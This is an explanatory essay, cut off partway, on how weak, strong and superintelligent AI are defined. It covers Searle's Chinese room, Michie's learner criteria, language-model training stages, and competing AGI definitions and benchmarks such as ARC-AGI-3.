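# Weak, strong and superintelligent AI: how the categories are defined and whether training methods explain them

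## What the three categories are, and how AI systems are trained

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing concerned with machines that do things people need intelligence to do, such as recognising a face or translating a letter. Writers often sort AI systems into three categories by capability. Weak AI, or narrow AI, is competent only at some tasks. Strong AI, which most researchers now call artificial general intelligence (AGI), has general ability at about the human level. Superintelligent AI, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is far more capable than people at almost everything.

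AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, is a standard example of weak AI. It plays Go better than the best human professionals but cannot play chess or read a letter. People disagree about whether any existing system qualifies as strong AI, so an imagined example is clearer. Suppose a firm could put one system into any of its desk jobs, and the system did each about as well as an ordinary employee. It could do the accounts, learn an unfamiliar piece of software and negotiate with a supplier. A superintelligent system would be able to outperform the whole staff of any research institute, in any field.

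"Weak" here means narrow, so a weak system can be very good at what it does. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, excludes AlphaGo from superintelligence because it is superhuman in only one domain. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are harder to classify. Genewein and colleagues regard current models as superhuman in many respects but not general enough to count as AGI.

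Some writers also use "strong AI" to mean superintelligence, and others use it to mean a conscious machine. The philosopher John Searle, who made the phrase famous, used it for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer has a mind. "Narrow" and "general" are clearer terms because they describe only breadth of ability, not whether a machine has a mind.

### The basic training methods

Most AI systems today are neural networks. A neural network is a very long calculation containing adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training is the procedure that sets those numbers. Programmers write this procedure (the learning algorithm), but they do not write the rules that the finished system (the trained model) follows. One algorithm can therefore produce very different models. For example, the same algorithm can produce a model that sorts photographs of pets or one that sorts X-rays,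 depending on which images it is run on.

Textbooks usually divide training methods into supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning. *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation* (Feldkamp, Giabbanelli and David, 2026) follows that division and places a fourth method, self-supervised learning, between the first two.

In supervised learning, the data comes with the right answers. For example, a person might label each of ten thousand photographs "cat" or "dog". If the network receives a photograph of a dog and outputs a probability of 0.3 that it shows a dog, the algorithm measures the error and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. After many passes through the photographs, the network does well on them, but its performance on photographs that were not in the set matters more. The label can also be a number, such as the price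 of a house, in which case the method is called regression.

Unsupervised learning uses training data that doesn't include the right answers. Suppose a shop has recorded how often each customer visits and how much each one spends. A common algorithm, k-means, starts from a chosen number of groups, say three, and places three centre points among the customers. It assigns each customer to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its own customers, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. One group may be people who come daily and spend very little. Somebody at the shop still has to decide what that group means and whether it is useful.

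Self-supervised learning takes data without labels and makes the answers out of the data itself, by hiding a part and training the network to predict it. With text, the hidden part is usually the next word. Given "The cat sat on the", the network outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and the original sentence supplies the answer, "mat". The size of the error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right word:

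loss = −ln p(next word | the words before it)

If the network gave "mat" a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.61; at 0.5, it is about 0.69. Training lowers the average loss over the whole body of text. The method is attractive mostly because it is cheaper. Feldkamp and colleagues point out that unlabelled data usually exists in very large quantities, while labelling by hand is slow and expensive.

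In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns from the results of its actions. For example, a neural network can learn to play a video game in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen must keep a ball in play. The network receives the picture on the screen and outputs "left" or "right". Its only feedback is the score, which doesn't show which move was correct. At first it moves at random and sometimes hits the ball by luck. The algorithm then makes the moves that came before the points more likely. Unlike supervised learning, RL has to work out which of several hundred earlier moves contributed to a point. It also has to keep trying moves that look worse, because otherwise it may never find a better way to play.

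The boundaries between these methods are not always firm. Genewein and colleagues describe the first stage of training a language model as "supervised pretraining", while *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial for electrical engineers, calls the same stage self-supervised. Both mean next-word prediction on a large body of text. The first label is defensible because every prediction has a definite right answer, and the second because no person had to attach that answer. So a claim that some kind of AI "comes from" supervised or unsupervised learning can be true or false depending on how the author uses the terms, even when everybody agrees on what the computer did.

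### Building a language model in 2026

Feldkamp and colleagues include a table that matches kinds of AI to kinds of learning, and for large language models they list "All". Developers train these models in stages that use different methods, and each stage starts from the parameters the previous one produced.

The companies with the strongest models publish few details of this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers everything after the first stage in one sentence of its section on the training process, which mentions "substantial post-training and fine-tuning". Fuller accounts come from groups that release their data and code. The best documented is the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, which describes a family of six models. The largest has about 375 billion parameters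 and uses 23 billion of them for any one token. (A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which language models read and write.)

Pretraining comes first. The K2 Team trained its largest model from scratch to predict the next token on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, computer code, mathematics and scientific literature. Some of this text was synthetic, and the team's software generated roughly 10 trillion tokens for pretraining the whole family of models. This stage takes leading companies weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than a hundred independent experts. Pretraining produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information and continues whatever text it receives. It is not yet a good assistant, since a plausible continuation of a question may be another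 question.

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training, which keeps the same objective but changes the data. K2-Horizon's mid-training used about 1.9 trillion carefully chosen tokens, including long documents and records of AI systems carrying out tasks with software tools. This stage also increased the amount of text the model can take in at once from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens.

Post-training covers everything after pretraining and usually includes instruction tuning, which is ordinary supervised learning. Developers collect requests paired with good responses, often written by people, and train the model to reproduce the responses. As in pretraining, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right next token, but the right tokens now come from demonstrations of how to answer.

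Reinforcement learning (RL) does change the training calculation, because the model now produces its own answers and receives a reward for them. The reward can be based on human judgments. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and its predictions serve as the score. The reward can also come from an automatic check, such as running a program's tests or comparing a sum with the known result, in which case researchers call it a verifiable reward. For K2-Horizon, the team used RL to train five copies of the model: one each for search, knowledge work, tool use and scientific reasoning, and a fifth for both following instructions and declining to answer when it should. Each copy worked in an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user, a verifier scored the outcome, and the algorithm made successful behaviour more likely.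 The team then combined the parameters of the five copies into one model, which took a few minutes and kept most of each copy's gains.

These later stages have no fixed order. The K2 Team finished with supervised training on demonstrations, to repair gaps that showed up in the combined model. The model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) was pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens and then went through two intermediate stages. Its developers next trained it on demonstrations first, then on pairs of better and worse answers, then with RL on following instructions, and finally with the help of several "teacher" models.

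The last ingredient is the computation a model does after training, when somebody uses it. A model can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and more steps mean more computation on that question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning, lives up high until somebody grinds it and stays dry until somebody drowns it. A model that answers at once offers "a sugar cube" and explains away the colour. A reasoning model goes through the clues, considers a pencil, a candle and coffee beans, and settles on the coffee bean. The example is adapted from real responses and is not a measurement. The model's parameters stay fixed throughout, but it has to learn during training how to use the extra steps well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company uses reinforcement learning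 to train its reasoning models to produce a long chain of thought, try different strategies and recognise mistakes.

For years pretraining took nearly all the computation used in training, and a language model was roughly a text predictor with minor refinements. Genewein and colleagues write that over the past year mid-training and post-training together have started to match and exceed pretraining in computation, though they give no figures for particular models. Cursor, which makes a code editor, scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on an unchanged base model, and its *Introducing Composer 1.5* says that post-training used more computation than pretraining the base model had. Composer 1.5 is specialised for programming, where automatic checks are plentiful. But in *K2-Horizon*, from November 2026, pretraining still accounts for most of the computation.

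### Does the method decide the category?

Popular accounts often match each category to a different training method, such as learning from labelled examples for weak AI and from unlabelled data for strong AI. A model like K2-Horizon fits this scheme poorly, because it was trained with self-supervised, supervised and reinforcement learning in turn. Training methods could still explain the categories in another way. Perhaps predicting a huge and varied body of text makes a system general, and only reinforcement learning can take it beyond the abilities of the people who wrote the text. Or perhaps the amount of computation and the range of the data matter more than the method, and several methods would produce the same result. The question is how far a system's training method determines which category it reaches.

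It matters for catastrophic risk because many threat models start with a system already in one of these categories, either general or far above human ability, and describe what could go wrong from there. Developers also make their training choices before anyone can test the result. The K2 Team had to base its key pretraining decisions on small-scale experiments, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably.

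## Weak and strong AI: three distinctions that share one pair of names

Asking what produces strong AI is only useful once it is clear what the phrase means, and writers have used "weak" and "strong" for at least three different distinctions. Besides Searle's question about minds and the more common one about breadth of ability, there is one from Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine learning, who asked whether a learning program can put what it has learned into a form that people can use. (Some experimenters also call two models "weak" and "strong" just because one is less capable than the other.)

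### Mind: Searle and the Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, defined weak AI as the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind. For example, a psychologist could write a theory of memory as a program and check whether it makes the same mistakes as people. Searle did not object to weak AI. Strong AI is the further view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and has other mental states, and that its program explains how people do the same. Because both terms name views about computers, no machine is, strictly speaking, a weak AI or a strong AI in this sense, though people often talk that way.

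Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The program could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, even though this isn't stated in the story, because Schank's team had given it general information about what happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI held that such a program understood the story.

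Searle replied with a thought experiment, now called the Chinese room. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules identify Chinese symbols only by their shapes, and they specify which symbols to pass out in response to the ones that come in. Unknown to Searle, the incoming symbols are stories and questions, and the outgoing ones are answers. The rules are so good that people outside can't distinguish the answers from a native speaker's. The argument can be set out in steps:

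1. A program consists only of formal rules, which deal with the shapes of symbols and not with their meanings.
2. A person who knows no Chinese could follow any such program by hand, including one that answers as well as a native speaker.
3. That person would still not understand Chinese.
4. A computer running the program has nothing relevant to understanding that the person lacks.
5. So running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

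Searle's more general term for what is missing is intentionality, the property of being about something, as beliefs and desires are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists two key claims behind the argument: brains cause minds, and syntax (formal rules) is not enough for semantics (meaning).

Step 2 is true only in principle. The largest K2-Horizon model uses 23 billion parameters for each token, and each parameter requires roughly one multiplication and one addition. A person doing one operation a second without a break would need nearly 1,500 years to produce a single token. The argument doesn't depend on speed, but intuitions about what such a slow and enormous process could understand may not be very reliable.

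Searle held that machines can think, because brains are machines, and that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours could think too. On this view, a physical system needs the same causal powers as a brain to think, and a program doesn't supply those. Searle compares this to a computer simulation of a rainstorm, which doesn't get anyone wet.

The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the person in the room is only part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. The system as a whole may understand Chinese even if the person doesn't. Searle answers that the person could memorise the rules and do every calculation in their head. The person would then contain the entire system but still not understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't either.

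This conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A house isn't made of glass even though its windows are. A defender of the systems reply can therefore say that the person now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle responds that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He adds that the only reason to believe the Chinese subsystem understands is that it gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. That's a fair complaint, but Searle also assumes something his opponents deny when he says that the Chinese subsystem knows only about squiggles. I don't think the thought experiment settles the central question of whether the right organisation of information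 processing can amount to understanding.

The robot reply, which Searle attributes to people at Yale, puts the computer inside a robot with a television camera and working limbs, so that its symbols have causal connections with actual hamburgers. Searle points out that this concedes that symbol manipulation alone is not enough for understanding. He then moves the room into the robot. Some of the incoming symbols now come from the camera, and some of the outgoing ones drive the motors, but the person inside doesn't know this and is still matching shapes. This answer also assumes that if the person doesn't understand, nothing else in the robot does, so it depends on his answer to the systems reply.

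In a third reply, which is closer to modern neural networks, the program simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responds by replacing the neurons with water pipes and having the person open and close the valves according to the rulebook. The right answers come out, but Searle thinks it absurd to say that the person and the pipes together understand Chinese.

Searle's argument does not depend on where the rules came from. Schank's team wrote theirs by hand, while a learning algorithm sets the parameters of a language model, but both systems run on formal operations that a person could in principle carry out. Searle says that the system would fail to understand Chinese "regardless of how it was programmed". If the argument works, choosing between labelled and unlabelled data cannot turn weak AI into strong AI in this sense.

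Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook defines weak AI as the idea that machines could act as if they were intelligent, and strong AI as the claim that machines that do so are actually thinking. The strong claim is close to Searle's, but the weak one differs because it is about what machines can do. Someone could agree with Searle that computers are useful for testing theories of memory and still doubt that any machine will ever hold a decent conversation.

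### Breadth: how "strong AI" came to mean general ability

By 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI" for machine intelligence with the full range of human abilities, and "narrow AI" for systems that do one specific job. He kept Searle's term but dropped the thesis about programs and minds. The 2020 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook notes that the meaning of "strong AI" had shifted towards programs that can solve a very wide variety of tasks, including new ones, as well as a person can. Other researchers avoided the ambiguity by adopting "artificial general intelligence".

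The shift is understandable because "weak" and "strong" sound like points on a scale of ability, and people who build AI systems mostly want to know what the systems can do. Breadth is also much easier to test. An examiner can give a system a hundred different tasks and count how many it completes, although people disagree about how many it must complete to count as general. No such test could settle Searle's question, because he stipulates that the Chinese room passes every test of Chinese.

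Breadth comes in degrees, too. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on game-playing programs, describes the field's progress from "specific (or narrow)" intelligence towards "somewhat more general intelligence". This description is mainly about methods, from early chess programs that relied on knowledge of chess to later programs that learn useful features for themselves. A general method doesn't necessarily produce a general system. DeepMind used one algorithm, AlphaZero, for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network can't play Go.

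### Learning and explanation: Michie's three criteria

Michie's distinction is about machine learning specifically. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, attribute three criteria to a paper that Michie published in 1988:

- A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data.
- A strong learner also outputs its hypotheses in symbolic form, for example as written rules.
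- An ultra-strong learner also teaches its hypothesis to a person, who then does better than people who study the same data without help.

Michie wanted to measure both how accurately a program predicted and whether people could understand what it had learned. *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills* uses a small chess problem to show that the more accurate program can be harder to understand. The task was to learn from labelled examples which arrangements of two kings and a rook are illegal. One program learned decision trees, which are branching series of questions. Given some extra features, its trees classified about 98% of new positions correctly, but each had 40 to 50 nodes and was hard to follow. Another program used inductive logic programming (ILP), a method that searches for logical rules that fit the examples. Its theories were short and clear, but the best scored only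 91%. For a different endgame, a computer produced a tree of 83 nodes that Michie called "an end-game theory for Martians". Such a tree is explicit enough to count as symbolic, but a chess player learns nothing from it.

Michie's interest in teaching came partly from problems that experts couldn't master alone. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) reports on a project for the US Army that studied the chess endgame of queen against two bishops. A computer had already built a database of the best play for all of the endgame's positions, about a hundred million. The project sent a winning line of 71 moves to thirteen chess masters and analysts and asked them to explain it. Of the three who replied, one compared the queen to a dog driving sheep into a pen, and another suspected that there was no organised pattern to find. Nobody could extract a usable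 theory from the database. Michie and Hayes-Michie also thought it dangerous to automate jobs such as air-traffic control with rules that people could not interpret.

Thirty years later, Muggleton and colleagues ran what they describe as the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning. They disguised the concept "grandparent" as a problem in fictitious chemistry so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about families. An ILP program called Metagol learned the rules from a few positive and negative examples. The participants were 43 cognitive science students with a good background in logic and in Prolog, the programming language the rules were written in.

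The researchers split the students at random. One group of 22 first studied the examples, tried to write down the rule, and answered seven questions about new cases. They then saw Metagol's rules and took a second, equivalent test. The other 21 did an unrelated task, then saw Metagol's rules and took the test. Only one student in the first group found the correct rule unaided, and the researchers left that student out of the scores.

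| Group | Mean score before seeing the rules (out of 7) | Mean score after seeing the rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tried to find the rule first (21 students scored) | 1.76 | 5.24 |
| Saw the rules immediately (21 students) | not tested | 4.33 |

The first group's improvement was statistically significant. Practice might account for some of it, but the second group had no earlier test and still scored far above 1.76. The difference between 5.24 and 4.33 was not significant. It is not very surprising that people do better once given the right rule, but a machine-written rule can be correct and still incomprehensible, so it is useful to know that the students could understand this one. The experiment tested one simple concept on students who could already read Prolog, so it provides little evidence about teaching harder ideas to other people.

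Later experiments had mixed results. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, 2020) found that machine-learned theories of simple two-player games helped people when the theories were within certain cognitive limits, but theories outside those limits left people worse off than learning alone. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write the explanations. An ILP program learned a strategy for finding faults in electrical circuits, and language models, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, turned it into plain English. Among 144 participants, these explanations gave no advantage over studying without them. A panel of three language models had rated explanations made this way above the hand-written templates of earlier studies, but two of the three, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were partly rating their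 own work. Short explanations by experts did help people who had started well, but only in an exploratory analysis. Today's models are much more capable and might teach better.

### Four systems under all three distinctions

The three distinctions are independent, and four cases make this easier to see. Two exist and two are imaginary.

| System | Does it have a mind? | How broad is it? | What kind of learner is it, in Michie's terms? |
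| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero's chess network | Not because of its program, if Searle is right | Narrow | Weak |
| A current language model | Disputed | Broad; whether it is general depends on the threshold | At least weak; sometimes strong |
| An imagined system that can do any desk job but has no experiences | No, by assumption | General | Could be any of the three |
| An imagined conscious machine that can only sort parcels | Yes, by assumption | Narrow | Could be any of the three |

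AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far better than any person, but it doesn't output its hypotheses about the game. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) showed that people can still learn from it. They searched the network's internal activity for patterns that correspond to chess ideas, and kept those that were absent from human games and that another AI system could learn to use. They then showed positions illustrating each idea, along with AlphaZero's moves, to four top grandmasters. Afterwards all four were better at finding such moves, though four people is a very small sample. This resembles ultra-strong learning, but the researchers extracted and taught the ideas, so AlphaZero alone is still a weak learner.

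Language models are harder to classify. They constantly produce explanations, but *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that these can be persuasive without accurately representing the basis of the model's conclusions. Such an explanation is not the model's hypothesis in symbolic form. But if a user gives the model some examples and asks for a program that fits them, the program is an explicit hypothesis that anyone can read and run, and it seems reasonable to call the model a strong learner on that task. The circuit experiment doesn't settle whether language models are ultra-strong learners, because the ILP program did the learning and the language models only explained the result.

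The imaginary cases show only that the definitions don't imply one another. Perhaps nothing could do every desk job without being conscious. That would be an important fact about minds, but showing it would take evidence, because it doesn't follow from the meaning of "general".

### Arguments that switch meanings

Searle argues that computers only manipulate symbols and therefore understand nothing, so strong AI, in the sense of a program that has a mind, is impossible. It is a common mistake to conclude that strong AI in the sense of general ability is also impossible. Searle assumes from the start of his thought experiment that the room answers as well as a native speaker, so the experiment can't show that a program is unable to do so. He says explicitly that a system could have human capacities in some realm "without having any intentionality at all", and gives a desk adding machine as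 an example.

A better sceptical argument is that systems that don't grasp meanings will fail in unfamiliar situations, where memorised patterns don't help. This may be true of some systems, but it is a prediction about performance, and people can test it by giving a system unfamiliar problems. If the system solves them, the claim that it doesn't really understand is no longer evidence that its abilities are limited.

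A system without understanding can still be dangerous. In Searle's robot example, the person's symbols move the robot's arms and legs whether or not the person knows it. If the symbols opened the valves at a chemical plant, the people nearby would be in as much danger as if the person knew what the symbols did. Whether a system has experiences matters a great deal for how people should treat it, but the harm it can do depends on its abilities, what it has access to and what it tends to do.

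The opposite inference also fails, since a system that can do almost any job doesn't automatically have a mind. Someone who rejects the Chinese room argument can hold that it does, but they need to support that claim with a theory of what minds are, not just a list of tasks the system has completed.

Although Michie's terms are about learning, they don't support the idea that strong AI has its own training method. They classify learners by what they can express, regardless of whether their data came with labels. Metagol learned from labelled examples, and its rules met the ultra-strong criterion in a test with students. AlphaZero needed no human labels and is a weak learner. Metagol is also very narrow, and nobody suggests that it has a mind. Muggleton and colleagues place most of modern machine learning under the weak criterion, so a neural network could surpass people at every task and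 still be "weak" in Michie's sense if it couldn't state what it had learned explicitly.

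## Human-level general intelligence: where the line is drawn

"General ability at about the human level" does not specify which tasks a system has to do or which people it has to match. Researchers and companies have set these criteria differently. In late 2026, people who agreed about what the best systems could do still disagreed about whether AGI existed.

The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has been loosely defined from the start. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and can reason with general knowledge. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined the term independently in 2001. The book that took Legg's phrase as its title also required an AGI to be able to learn to solve problems it didn't know about when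 it was built. Neither definition specifies how to assess a system that can prove theorems but forgets the previous day's conversation.

### Paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Applying this definition requires no theory of intelligence, because someone could in principle list the jobs in an economy, weight them by pay and check how many a system does better than the people who hold them. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed a similar test for what he calls transformative AI. An employer tries out an AI agent in a job without knowing it is an AI, and the agent passes if the employer decides to hire it. AI counts as transformative once it can pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay.

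Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that the companies' definitions differ on whether AI must match people or beat them, and on whether it must do so at all tasks or only most. Google's definition covers only cognitive tasks, which excludes bricklaying, while OpenAI's has no such limit. None of the definitions specifies which humans the AI should be compared with. A system could translate Portuguese better than a randomly chosen adult, who probably speaks none, and still be much worse than a professional translator.

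The economic line also moves as systems improve. If software does bookkeeping for almost nothing, bookkeeping stops being a large part of economically valuable work, and what remains is mostly work that software can't do. A system could keep improving for years without outperforming people at "most" of what is left. Fixing the list of jobs as of a certain date would solve this, but OpenAI's definition doesn't do that.

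Microsoft and OpenAI once used a much simpler economic test. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) describes a leaked agreement under which a system met the threshold if it could generate $100 billion in profit. According to Fletcher and Khan, the figure mattered because Microsoft's right to benefit from OpenAI's work depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Accountants can check a profit, but profits depend on prices and competitors as well as ability, and a narrow product such as a search engine can make large profits.

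### Levels of performance and breadth

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a framework called *Levels of AGI*, which treats how well a system performs and how broad it is as separate questions. It has five levels of performance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel restate the thresholds in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025):

| Level | Performance required |
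| --- | --- |
| 1. Emerging | About that of an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

A system at any level can be narrow or general. AlphaGo is a virtuoso narrow system, and the chatbots of 2024 were emerging general ones. To count as general at a given level, a system has to reach the threshold on most cognitive tasks, but it doesn't need a body. Those tasks include learning new skills and recognizing when to ask a person for help.

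This separation clears up some disputes. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, believes that AGI arrived with the first large language models. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the early language models, which were barely articulate but general. Someone who objects that those models were much worse than people at most jobs disagrees with him only about what level of performance should count as AGI.

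This framework still has only two values for breadth, and "most tasks" covers both a system that can do 55% of them and one that can do 95%. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore propose five grades of generality as well. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which scores several definitions for usability, gives this one only partial marks for testability because Morris and her colleagues set requirements for a future set of tests but did not supply the tests.

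### A battery of tests for the mind

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as broad and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities to test from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by studying which test scores rise and fall together across people. Most major intelligence tests now follow this theory. The framework gives ten domains equal weight, and a system that scores 100% counts as an AGI.

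| Domain | GPT-4 (2023), out of 10 | GPT-5 (2025), out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving what it knows, without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
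| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total, out of 100** | **27** | **57** |

Many of the questions are easy for people, such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. The tasks on which GPT-5 scores zero include recalling the gist of a story after a delay and applying a user's correction in later conversations without a reminder. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude physical skills and specialised professional knowledge, so their target differs from OpenAI's. A well-educated adult can't audit a bank without further training, and an AGI in this sense might not be able to either.

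Tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in machines. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so a psychologist can learn a lot from a short set of tests and safely leave out things that every adult can do. Neither shortcut is safe with AI. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated the abilities of several AI systems on eight dimensions. Language and factual knowledge were among the strongest in nearly all the systems. Object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when nobody can see them, was among the weakest. Babies acquire it in their first years, and it isn't one of the abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues list.

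Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a different list of ten faculties, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking). They would give the same tasks to the system and to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school, then report what percentage of the adults the system beats in each faculty. They think a system below the median in even one faculty would probably struggle with some real tasks. The profiles they present are all imaginary, because good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition mostly don't exist yet.

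### Averages and weak spots

Suppose a system scores 100 in eight of the ten domains and 0 in the other two. Its arithmetic mean is 80, which sounds close to human level. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0 because a single zero makes the product zero. Its minimum is also 0. But it passes any test that requires human-level performance in most domains. The table compares it with two similar systems.

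| Scores in the ten domains | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | At least 90 in most domains? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 in eight, 0 in two | 80 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 100 in eight, 10 in two | 82 | 63 | 10 | Yes |
| 80 in all ten | 80 | 80 | 80 | No |

Whether the zeros matter depends on the system's tasks, and most jobs use several abilities at once. If each task draws on three domains picked at random, the first system can do only about 47% of them (8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8), even though it is perfect in 80% of the domains. It would therefore fail a "most tasks" test despite passing a "most domains" test.

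Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, criticises the arithmetic mean for letting strengths make up for missing abilities. He recalculated the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues with a family of averages that penalise weak spots more and more:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores. The formula gives the arithmetic mean at p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and gives the harmonic mean at p = −1. Lower values of p penalize low scores more. GPT-5 scores 58 with the arithmetic mean, 16 with the geometric mean and 0 with the harmonic mean. Fourati's arithmetic mean is one point higher than the published total. Averaged over p from −1 to 1, GPT-5 scores 24 and GPT-4 scores 7.

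GPT-5's score of 16 depends on how zeros are handled. GPT-5 scores zero for storing memories, so its true geometric mean is 0. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, and making that number a hundred times larger would raise the 16 to about 25. All these averages put the line in the same place, because no domain can score above 100 and a mean of 100 therefore requires 100 in every domain. They differ only in how far from the line they place a system, which matters for forecasts and for anyone who wants to count a score of 80 as human-level general intelligence.

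Researchers call such uneven profiles "jagged". People are uneven too, so in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) measure an AI system's jaggedness against the human pattern. For each task, they subtract the human average from the system's score and divide by the human standard deviation. On a mathematics competition with 15 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 against a human average of 6.24, or 1.99 standard deviations above it. On a set of visual puzzles, it was 1.02 below. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results, here 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations above the human average on the two tasks, for an index of 0.91, so it was better at both and less jagged. Two tasks are only enough to illustrate the method. A low index also doesn't imply competence, because a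 system that is equally far below the human average on every task has an index of 0.

### Efficiency at learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues against measuring intelligence by skill, because unlimited training data can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks but leave it with little ability to handle new ones. A student who passes an exam after reading one chapter has shown more intelligence than one who memorised ten thousand past papers and got the same mark. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what it started with, how much experience it had and how different the new tasks are from the old.

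ARC-AGI-3, the latest in a series of tests based on this idea, puts a system into small games without instructions. The system has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what the goal is. To score each completed level, the examiners divide a human baseline, roughly the median tester's number of actions, by the system's number of actions and square the result (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). A system that needs 40 actions where the baseline is 20 gets 25%. Blind trial and error therefore scores very low, even if it eventually works.

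GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the software around it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them.

This measures efficiency inside the game, though Chollet's definition also takes account of earlier experience. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million by the age of twenty. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, tens of thousands of times as many. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to consume the whole internet. The comparison is not entirely fair, because people also learn from years of sight and touch and start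 with brains shaped by evolution. Still, the same model can look very quick or very slow at learning, depending on whether its training data is counted.

### Is the thing being classified the model or the whole system?

A harness is the software that passes information to a model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize, which runs the test, used two harnesses with GPT-6 Astra. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with the provider adapter, at a cost of about $19,000.

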